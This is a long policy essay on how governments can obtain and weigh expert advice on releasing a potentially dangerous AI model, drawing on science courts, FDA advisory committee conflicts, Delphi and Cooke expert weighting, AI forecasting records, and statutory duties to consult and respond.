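American federal courts do not give advisory opinions. In July 1793 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, asked the Supreme Court's justices on President Washington's behalf for help with legal questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined by letter in August, giving three reasons: the Constitution separates the branches of government, they sat on a court of last resort, and the Constitution provides for the president to seek written opinions from the heads of his departments.

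Later judges based the refusal on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". They also argued that two parties with something to lose will find better evidence and arguments than a government asking a general question, and that a court that has advised on a policy will find it hard to judge that policy impartially later. Some state courts do give advisory opinions. The highest court of Massachusetts, for example, advises the state's governor and legislature.

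An American official who wants to know whether she may restrict a model therefore asks government lawyers, mainly at the Justice Department. They can answer in days, but they work for the administration whose powers they are assessing. A judge becomes involved only if somebody sues after the decision.

### How a science court would work

Kantrowitz's proposal concerns the factual part of the minister's question. In 1967 he was running an industrial research laboratory, and he distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often arrived with fixed opinions and were not publicly accountable. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) identifies three elements in his original plan: separating the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separating the judge from the advocate, and publishing the result. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a standing group of scientific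 judges.

A White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz turned this into a procedure in 1976. Interested groups would propose advocates for each side, and the court would choose among them much as agencies choose contractors. A referee would collect each side's factual claims and find out which ones the other side accepted. Only the contested claims would go to a hearing, where the advocates would cross-examine each other.

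The judges would come from fields close to the disputed one, so that they could follow the argument but had not already taken a position. In a dispute about an AI model, they might be network engineers, statisticians and people who investigate industrial accidents. Their report would list the claims both sides accepted, their findings on contested claims, and the claims the evidence could not settle. It would not recommend policy. *Proposed Science Court* explains that any finding would stand only until new evidence arose.

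About 250 people attended a conference on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter, who then replaced Gerald Ford as president, had supported the general idea during the campaign, but his White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that neither side in Washington wanted an institution that might be hard to control.

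The name also did harm, according to Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force. In *The Science Court* (1993), he recalled that it reminded people of the authorities who had condemned Galileo. Critics feared that ministers and journalists would treat the findings as final and leave out the qualifications, and that dissenting researchers would lose funding.

### Minnesota, and some smaller trials

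The best-known attempt to convene a science court failed. Two electric utilities wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line across farmland in western Minnesota. Governor Rudy Perpich's staff sorted the dispute into compensation, legal procedure, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it, according to the November 1978 news pages of Physics Today (*US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*).

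The utilities accepted Governor Perpich's narrow agenda. The farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could run, and whether the utilities should be able to take land without the owner's consent. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge. He rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

The farmers had not opposed a science court in principle. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* notes that their newsletter carried articles in favour of one in December 1977. But Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, who interviewed protesters, concluded that health had never been the farmers' main concern and had become prominent partly because official procedures gave them a place to raise it. Their basic complaint was that they were losing land for a public benefit they doubted, and no finding about electric fields could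 have resolved that.

A review of nuclear fusion designs in the same year went better. The agency that became the US Department of Energy had eleven designs to assess, and its officials thought ordinary peer review would take too long. They appointed advocates for each design, critics to look for its weaknesses, and a panel to score it. James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, told Physics Today that when an advocate produced convincing evidence, the critics sometimes ended up agreeing with him. Decker also found that some critics did not fully understand their role, or took it less seriously than others. The advocates had usually helped develop the design, so their reputations were at stake, but no product launch depended on the result.

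Kantrowitz attributed the difference to power, since the agency could impose the procedure while the governor had to ask for consent. He also pointed to a dispute over routine breast X-rays, in which the possibility of a science court was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines.

### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

Many critics of the science court thought that nobody could separate factual questions from political values. Casper, a physicist, argued that choosing which factual questions matter already depends on those values. In Minnesota, a science court limited to health questions would have treated the need for a power line as settled, which suited the utilities.

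Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, reply that a hearing doesn't have to separate facts from values completely. It needs to remove only the blatant policy preferences on which the sides differ. Values that both sides share can stay because they don't affect the result. A hearing could then take up a factual question such as "How many cancers will this plant cause?", which they argue is different from asking "How many should we accept?"

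Mazur tested this on a different power-line dispute, in New York. He refereed between two scientists who thought the lines could be dangerous, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, and four who did not. In their first list of claims, Marino and Becker wrote that the electric fields "can" cause biological effects, that such effects were "likely", and that nobody could show the fields to be harmless. The other side objected that no evidence could refute such claims. In the revised list, Marino and Becker named measurable effects, such as changes in growth, blood pressure and reaction time, in people exposed for as little as five years. Two of the opposing experts found these claims specific enough to dispute.

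The two sides had argued for about three years with almost no direct contact. One expert turned out not to hold the view that Marino and Becker had attributed to him, so that disagreement ended at once. This was one small exchange by letter, and Marino and Becker helped write the account of it, but Mazur later reported similar results from other small trials.

Claims about AI models are vague in the same way. No result could refute "the model may be able to assist attacks on hospitals". A referee would send that claim back until it read something like "with ten hours of computing and no human help, the model takes control of this test network in at least 20% of attempts". Twenty attempts with six successes would be too few to settle the revised claim, but 200 attempts with 60 successes would support it.

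Mazur and his colleagues make a good case that people can separate facts from values once they have agreed on the question. They do less to answer Casper's objection about who chooses the question. A hearing on whether a model can break into a network would not address whether a private company should be building the model, and campaigners who care mostly about the second question would have reason to stay away. The best remedy is probably to let both sides and the minister add questions, as long as each has a factual answer.

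### Cross-examining the evidence about one model

The minister's question contains several smaller ones, and the table shows which body could answer each.

| What the minister wants to know | Kind of question | International Court of Justice | Canadian-style reference | Science court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a state stop a release that could harm other countries? | Legal | Yes, if a UN body asks | Perhaps, where national law depends on it | No |
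| Does national law let her delay this model? | Legal | No | Yes | No |
| How often does it take control of a test network? | Factual | Only from other people's findings | Allowed, but judges lack the skills | Yes |
| Would it do as well against a real hospital? | Factual, with much judgement | Only from other people's findings | Allowed, but judges lack the skills | In part |
| Is a 25% chance too high? | Value | No | No | No |

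On the two factual questions, she could learn things from cross-examination that a written report might leave out, because a witness questioned by an informed opponent cannot easily omit unfavourable figures. An advocate for delay could ask the developer's head of testing how many attempts the team made, when it stopped each one, and whether anyone checked for signs that the model knew it was in a test. An advocate for release could ask the government's testers whether their mock network had the defences of a real one.

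Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, objected that adversarial procedure serves fairness more than truth. A skilled questioner can make a careful scientist look unsure and let a confident one escape scrutiny. Judges who understand statistics would be harder to fool than a jury, but a developer could still spend far more on its advocate than a university group could. A public fund for the side with less money would reduce this imbalance.

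Questioning also cannot supply data that do not exist. In Mazur's trials, the claims still disputed at the end were always ones that nobody could yet resolve. He concluded that the judges were probably unnecessary, and that a referee who listed the agreed facts and the disputed ones would be enough.

AI may be a partial exception. If the experts disagree because a model has had only 20 attempts, testers can quickly run another 180, whereas nobody could find out in a month what five years of exposure to a power line does to people. A science court for AI could therefore order a test instead of reporting that the evidence was inconclusive. This would work for the network attack, but not for the claim that people may lose control of much more capable systems, since nobody has those systems to test.

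Getting the developer to attend would be difficult. Whenever Mazur and his colleagues tried such a procedure, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, but the winning side had to be prodded. One expert who defended the New York line said that a hearing might give his opponent's arguments credibility they did not deserve. A developer that is free to release its model is on the winning side, so it has little to gain from a hearing. It would want one soon if a regulator could hold the model back until the facts were clearer.

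Secrecy is another problem, because the task force wanted its hearings open to the public and attackers would learn from parts of this one. The judges could hear the details of an attack in private and publish only the findings. The referee's stage would cause less trouble and suit the minister's timetable better. AISI and the developer could exchange written claims in a week or two, correct misunderstandings, and give her a page of what they agreed on and a page of what they did not. She could then ask for tests on the disputed points while there was still time to run them.

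## How panels choose members and turn disagreement into a finding

A referee would rely on experts to make claims about the minister's model, and a standing panel needs them to judge such claims. Many of the best-informed candidates have ties to a developer. If a panel excludes these candidates to reduce the risk of a biased finding, it loses some of what they know. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for AI, but researchers have measured it for the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

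### Do financial ties change votes?

The FDA has about 30 committees of outside experts. After a drug's maker presents its case, the committee often votes on whether the agency should approve the drug. Members disclose their financial interests and the transcripts record their votes, so researchers can compare the two.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. If 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, these ratios would correspond to about 69% and 88% of the other two groups. Members with ties to both the sponsor and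 its competitors voted much like members with none (an odds ratio of 1.16, not statistically significant).

An earlier and smaller study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), found a weaker link. Researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen examined votes at 76 meetings about specific drugs. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Oddly, the link came from ties to competitors rather than to the sponsor, though only 11 meetings had usable data on sponsor ties. The researchers suggest that any tie to industry may go with a favourable attitude towards industry in general. Without the conflicted members' votes, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but no outcome would have changed.

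A bias that is small on average can still decide a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside the study's sample, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Later studies have not settled whether members with financial ties are more likely to vote for approval. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), Cooper and Golec found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link when they used a broader one. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence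 on members mixed. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of supporting the product. An AI panel that held open hearings should therefore ask all speakers to disclose who paid for their trip.

None of these studies can show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, which would produce the same pattern. The cause hardly matters to the minister, since a panel full of one developer's consultants would probably lean towards that developer either way.

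### What exclusion costs

The FDA can grant a waiver to an advisory committee member who has a conflict of interest if it needs her expertise. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on this index, and members without them averaged 0.31. The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers and found 70 people with enough expertise. Many of the 70 would also have needed waivers, because government and industry want the same experts.

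Publication counts are a crude measure of expertise, and the FDA, which commissioned the study, had an interest in keeping its waivers. Public Citizen's researchers were more hopeful, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%.

Exclusion can also have unintended effects. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress in effect barred members with conflicts, average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval went up, perhaps because specialists are harder to impress. Similarly, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

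In practice, the FDA now seldom has to choose. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 496 invitations to meetings of the committees that review opioids between 2018 and 2025. Members stood aside 15 times, and the FDA granted one financial waiver. But the agency still hasn't published the guidance on financial interests that a law required more than 13 years ago, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar cases alike. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has also looked less closely at patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies. An AI panel that screened its engineers but not its campaigners would have the same gap.

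For the minister's panel, this evidence supports a narrower rule than excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry. The panel should exclude anyone who holds shares in the model's developer or is paid to advise it, but it could probably keep people with ties to several developers. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a drug researcher may consult for many companies while a former AI engineer often holds shares in just one. Shares in a rival are also a problem, because their owner might gain if the minister delayed the model. Public Citizen's data don't suggest that people with ties to competitors voted against a drug, but there are far fewer frontier AI companies than drug companies, and a delay to one could greatly benefit another.

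The panel can still hear from people it excludes. The developer's engineers could answer its questions and correct its mistakes without taking part in the finding. The EU's scientific panel, which bars current employees of model providers, could use its public hearings for this.

### Negotiated consensus

Suppose the panel members' estimates of the chance that the model can carry out the attack range from 5% to 80%. The minister needs one finding, or at least a clear explanation of why there isn't one.

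The members could negotiate a text until nobody objects. This makes them answer each other's arguments, and the minister's opponents will find it hard to dismiss a statement that every expert on the panel accepted. But the easiest way to reach agreement is to leave out the disputed points, which may be the most important ones.

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Scientists disagreed about how much faster the ice sheets might flow into the sea, so the range left out that acceleration. The IPCC disclosed this in its summary, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2019 a group led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber instead asked 22 specialists for their individual estimates. Their combined estimates suggested that a rise of more than two metres by 2100 was plausible under high warming.

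An AI panel would probably face more pressure to weaken its wording. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect AI developers to have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Even without such pressure, a minister learns almost nothing from a sentence which says that the model "may assist attackers", because members who think the chance is 5% and members who think it is 80% can all sign it.

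### A recorded vote with dissents

FDA committee members vote at the same time by pressing buttons, and then each explains their vote for the record. No member can wait to see how the chair votes, and the agency learns how many members disagreed and why.

However, a yes-or-no vote discards most of what the members know. Suppose the minister asks ten experts whether the chance of a successful attack is above 25%. Six think it is 26% and four think it is 5%. The panel votes yes by six to four, although the average estimate is below 18%.

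The wording of the question may also have influenced the results of FDA committee votes, since committees have voted on substantially different versions of the same regulatory question, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

Splitting a question into parts can reverse the answer. Suppose an attack requires a model both to find a weakness and to avoid detection, and three experts vote on each part. One thinks the model can do both, one thinks it can only find the weakness, and one thinks it can only avoid detection. The panel votes yes on each part by two to one, so it seems to have found that the model can carry out the attack. But two of the three experts believe it cannot, so whoever chooses between asking one question and asking two also decides the outcome.

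If members write down their probabilities before they vote, and the panel publishes these with the dissents, the minister can see both problems for herself.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to gather numerical estimates from experts without a meeting. A facilitator sends every expert the same question and collects their estimates and reasons. She then sends back an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the spread and the main arguments, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, she reports the final median and spread.

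In a Delphi group, nobody knows who wrote what, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change his mind without embarrassment. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so specialists with strong opinions might gain less from the procedure.

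The main danger is that experts move towards the median because it is the median. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start and from roughly 170 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth. A facilitator can guard against unjustified convergence by asking anyone who changes an estimate to name the argument that persuaded them, and by reporting the first-round spread alongside the final one.

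Delphi studies also take time, and busy experts drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a newer version that uses generative AI to speed up the rounds. That could help a minister who needs advice within weeks, though she should check who built the AI that summarises the experts' arguments.

### Performance weights: Cooke's method

Consensus, votes and Delphi usually give every expert the same influence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a five-step method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

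1. An analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field, often about ten. She knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each test question and for the real one, every expert states three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, *C*. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares *p* and the actual shares *s*. Over *N* questions, the analyst computes 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summing over the four intervals. *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, and the analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
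4. She calculates an information score, *I*, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question she takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this span that each of an expert's four intervals covers, the score for the question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), and *I* is the average over all the questions.
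5. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. The analyst can fix the threshold, for example at 5%, or choose the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. She then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

An expert who gives very wide ranges can get a good *C*, but her *I* will be low. If the middle value is at the centre of her range from the 5% to the 95% value, her *I* is about 0.4 when that range covers half the span and about 1.8 when it covers a tenth. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration, because *C* can fall by a factor of several hundred, while *I* seldom varies by more than a factor of a few.

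Suppose three experts have each answered ten test questions. The minister asks them what share of 100 attempts would succeed against a hospital network that staff are monitoring. The average of each expert's distribution is her estimate of the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The figures are invented, but the values of *C* follow from the formula.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | *C* | *I* | Weight | Estimated chance |
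|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 88% | 10% |
| Ben | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 12% | 30% |
| Carla | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 0 | 80% |

The panel's estimate is 40% with equal weights, but about 12% with Cooke's weights and a threshold of 5%. A minister who would hold the model back at any estimate above 25% would therefore block it under equal weights and allow it under Cooke's.

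Carla could still be right about this model. Her score shows that she is too sure of herself, since six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, but not that her 80% is too high. Like Ben, she mostly missed because the true answer was above her highest value. The method reduces the influence of experts who guess too low, but it does not correct their estimates.

With only ten questions, the weights also depend a good deal on luck. If one of the three answers above Ben's highest value had fallen slightly below it, his *C* would have been 0.31, his weight 41% and the panel's estimate 18%.

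### Does weighting work, and who writes the test?

A weighted estimate tends to do well on the questions used to set its weights, so a fair comparison sets the weights on some of the test questions and checks the combined estimate on the rest. In 2008, Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weights had no clear advantage over equal weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke did the same with 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 26 of them. Cooke was testing his own method, but he has made the data available to others. Performance weights probably help, though less than a comparison on the questions used to set them would suggest.

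A more serious objection for AI is that good test questions are scarce. They need to resemble the real question, but nobody has records of past catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without past data to calibrate on, and that few people know both AI and the field in which it could do harm. An engineer who can predict how many hospitals will suffer outages next year may be no better than anyone else at predicting what a new model can do.

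The minister's testing institute could run the model on a dozen mock networks, keep the results secret for a day, and ask the experts to predict them. These would be good test questions because they concern the same model as the minister's question and a similar task.

Scoring experts on test questions cannot replace conflict-of-interest rules, because a consultant to the developer could answer every test question honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the one answer that matters to her client.

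An analyst may also ask experts about each step of an attack instead of the whole attack. Suppose the experts agree that the model has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps. If success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing all five is 33%. If a model that completes one step always completes the rest, the chance is 80%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model's abilities tend to improve together. A panel that assumed independence could therefore badly understate the danger even if every expert's answers were correct.

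### Words that stand for probabilities

Once a panel has a probability estimate, it still has to convey that estimate to the minister. The word "could" in the letter from AISI's directors fits almost any probability, whereas IPCC reports use terms with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

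Readers don't follow these definitions closely. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the IPCC meant. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Volunteers who were given the table of definitions still erred in the same direction.

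Budescu's team later ran a similar experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern almost everywhere. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word in each sentence, the answers came closer to the official meaning. The volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake. A minister with a scientific adviser might do better, but she will probably repeat the finding to colleagues and journalists who don't have one.

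The error could change her decision. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 6% chance that the model can carry out the attack and writes "very unlikely". If she reads that as 20% and her threshold is 10%, she will hold back a model she would have allowed had she known the panel's estimate. Even a reader who knows the scale cannot tell from "unlikely" whether the panel means 5% or 30%, so the panel should print the number as well as the word.

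### How well have experts forecast AI?

Combining experts' estimates is of limited use if they are all wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested this with forecasts it collected in 2022 from 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in earlier prediction contests.

The participants underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The four measures all depended on the same improvement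 in language models, so the results were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The institute's newer panel shows the same tendency. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the article that this score meant five problems out of 15, so a few lucky answers could have changed it a lot.

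In spring 2026 the panel estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected the length to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. In less than three weeks, AI had covered most of the growth that the experts expected by December.

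Some forecasts have overestimated progress. Forecasters expected too much progress in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, were also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, first put actual progress at about 65% of its pace and later at about 75%.

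A panel could therefore start from the recent trend and explain any departure from it, and it shouldn't just add a fixed amount to every estimate. In the 2022 study, the median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than a simple continuation of the trend. The panel should also give each finding an expiry date or name the events that would make it invalid. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at their workshop that a significantly more capable model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update, even if no update is due.

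The minister can also allow for the usual direction of the error. If her threshold is 10% and the panel estimates 8%, a record of underestimates is a reason to ask for more tests before she approves the model.

The record is far less helpful on the long-term risks that worry AISI's directors. In the 2022 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. A panel that weighted its members by their test scores would have no evidence that the weights made its answer to such a question more accurate. Even individual experts are very unsure about dates. The institute's median expert in 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it arrives this century, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. The institute's definition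 is demanding, since AI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On questions like these, a panel helps the minister more by reporting the spread of opinion and the reasons for it than by giving one combined number.

The Forecasting Research Institute estimates in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems have probably caught up with human superforecasters on a standard set of questions, although it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. A panel could use such systems to get a second estimate within minutes. But Jackson and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems help to assess the dangers of systems like themselves.

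The forecasting record also complicates the choice of members. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress over the past 18 months, while AI experts were too cautious and superforecasters even more so, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders have the most to gain from AI, but they may also have predicted its progress best, perhaps because they see models months before anyone else. A panel could ask them for forecasts, publicly score their accuracy and use the forecasts as evidence, without giving the companies a vote on whether their own models are safe.

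## Legal status: what the law can require of advisers and governments

Suppose the minister's panel has done its work well and estimates a 25% chance that the model can carry out the attack. The law determines whether she must wait for that estimate, respond to it, or explain why she acted against it. It also determines how easily she could have dismissed the panel before it finished.

Governments use seven main arrangements, which from weakest to strongest are informal advice, a body created by executive order, a committee chartered under a general law, a body with its own statute, a duty to consult, a duty to respond, and a duty to justify departing from the advice. The first four affect how hard it is to get rid of an adviser, while the three duties concern what the government must do with the advice. Lawmakers can combine these arrangements, and some bodies have a statute and all three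 duties.

### Ways to create an adviser

A minister can get advice within an hour by phoning an expert she trusts, and few rules govern whom she calls or whether that person owns shares in the AI developer concerned. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 applies when officials seek advice from a group. An official who asks five researchers for their separate opinions is outside the Act, but if she asks them to agree on a recommendation, she probably has to comply with it. The Act would not normally cover phone calls like those that reportedly led Trump to postpone his executive order in May 2026, although those calls may have affected policy more than most committees do.

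An executive order can create a more formal body within weeks. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major computer break-ins. The secretary was to extend the board every two years "unless otherwise directed by the President". The board had members from government and industry, and in a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service it found the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks on American telephone companies, and no law required the department to let its members finish.

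FACA adds some rules that outsiders can enforce. For each committee, an agency must file a charter, announce meetings, open them to the public unless an exemption applies, and make the committee's papers available. The members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the agency must guard against improper influence from special interests or from whoever appointed the members. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

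A 2020 case shows how the balance rule works. Attorney General William Barr had set up a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights group, sued, and Judge John Bates ruled that the commission had broken the Act. He later let the commission publish its report only with a disclaimer about the violation. A commission on frontier AI made up entirely of company executives might break the Act in the same way. The remedy would be modest, since the government would remain free to follow the commission's advice.

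Only the legislature can abolish a body that has its own statute. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Its mission, set out in the DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016), is to give the Energy Secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations", but it cannot order the department to do anything.

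A statute can also give the adviser a right to evidence. After the Energy Department narrowed the board's access to its sites and staff in 2018, Congress replaced the board's right to "ready access" with one to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had assigned to a site. The EU's panel on AI also has a basis in legislation, but it has no comparable right to documents. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis.

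### Duties to consult, respond and explain

A duty to consult requires the government to ask a named body for advice before it decides. Under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Home Secretary may not ask Parliament to change a drug's legal class "except after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council" on the Misuse of Drugs. A court could strike down a change made without asking the council. But a minister who has asked may reject the advice, as the government lawfully did in January 2009 when it moved cannabis into a stricter class.

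The main benefit of a duty to consult is that the advice exists before the government decides. It would have helped in the Mythos case, where officials could act without considering the American testing centre's results. But the duty can delay urgent decisions, so one for AI would need a short deadline and an exception for emergencies.

A duty to respond begins when the advice arrives. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB tells the companies and agencies that receive its advice, "We can only make recommendations". It asks them all to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

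Section 1135 of the transport title of the U.S. Code requires the Transportation Secretary to give a "formal written response" to each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. If the department accepts any part, the response must include a timetable, and if it refuses any part, the response must give detailed reasons. The board publishes the recommendations and responses in a free online database. For airline safety, the secretary must also send Congress a yearly report that explains any missed deadlines.

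This exposes inaction, because a department that ignores a recommendation leaves a visible gap in the record. But the U.S. Code sets no penalty for a late or weak reply. In 2002 Congress passed a provision telling transport officials to "fully comply" with the duty to reply to recommendations on pipeline safety, which suggests that they had been neglecting it.

The DNFSB's procedure is more demanding, because the board gets a second chance to make its case. The steps are in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

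1. The board sends the Energy Secretary a draft, with its findings and data, at least 30 days before the final recommendation. The secretary can comment.
2. The board publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must state whether he "accepts or rejects, in whole or in part" what the board recommends. The board can allow up to 45 days more.
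4. If he rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it.
5. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. He publishes it with his reasoning and sends both to six congressional committees.
6. He has 90 days to plan how to carry out whatever he accepts, and normally a year to finish.

A final refusal would take about 105 days from the first draft if the secretary used all the standard time and the board reaffirmed its view immediately. Actual disputes can take longer. The Department of Energy (2021) sent Congress its final decision and reasoning on the board's Recommendation 2020-1 on nuclear safety rules in October 2021, at least nine months after the recommendation. Such a delay is tolerable for a building that will stand for decades, but the minister's model would have been on sale for most of that time.

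A faster route applies to an "imminent or severe threat". The board sends its recommendation to the president as well as the secretary, and the president decides whether to accept it. The board promptly publishes the recommendation, and the president must give Congress his reasons. The law sets no number of days for his decision. This route would suit a case involving a dangerous AI model better than the ordinary procedure, especially if a department wanted to protect a company it was promoting.

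A duty to justify departure goes further. The government must explain why its decision differs from the advice, and a court may assess the explanation. The Clean Air Act provides for a Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), seven experts who review the science behind American air-quality limits. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes a rule that differs from the committee's recommendations in any important respect, it must publish "an explanation of the reasons for such differences".

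The UK Climate Change Committee operates under all three duties. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must obtain and consider the committee's advice before it sets a carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's emissions over five years. If ministers choose a different level, they must "publish a statement setting out the reasons for that decision". By the end of June each year, the committee also reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must answer its points by 15 October. Because the dates are fixed, MPs and journalists know when to ask for the reply.

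| Arrangement | Example | Who can end it | Who can enforce its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Calls to individual experts | The official | Nobody |
| Executive order | Cyber Safety Review Board | The president | The president |
| Charter under FACA | Commission on policing, 2020 | The agency, or lapse after two years | Courts, on balance and openness |
| Own statute | DNFSB | The legislature | Mainly the legislature |
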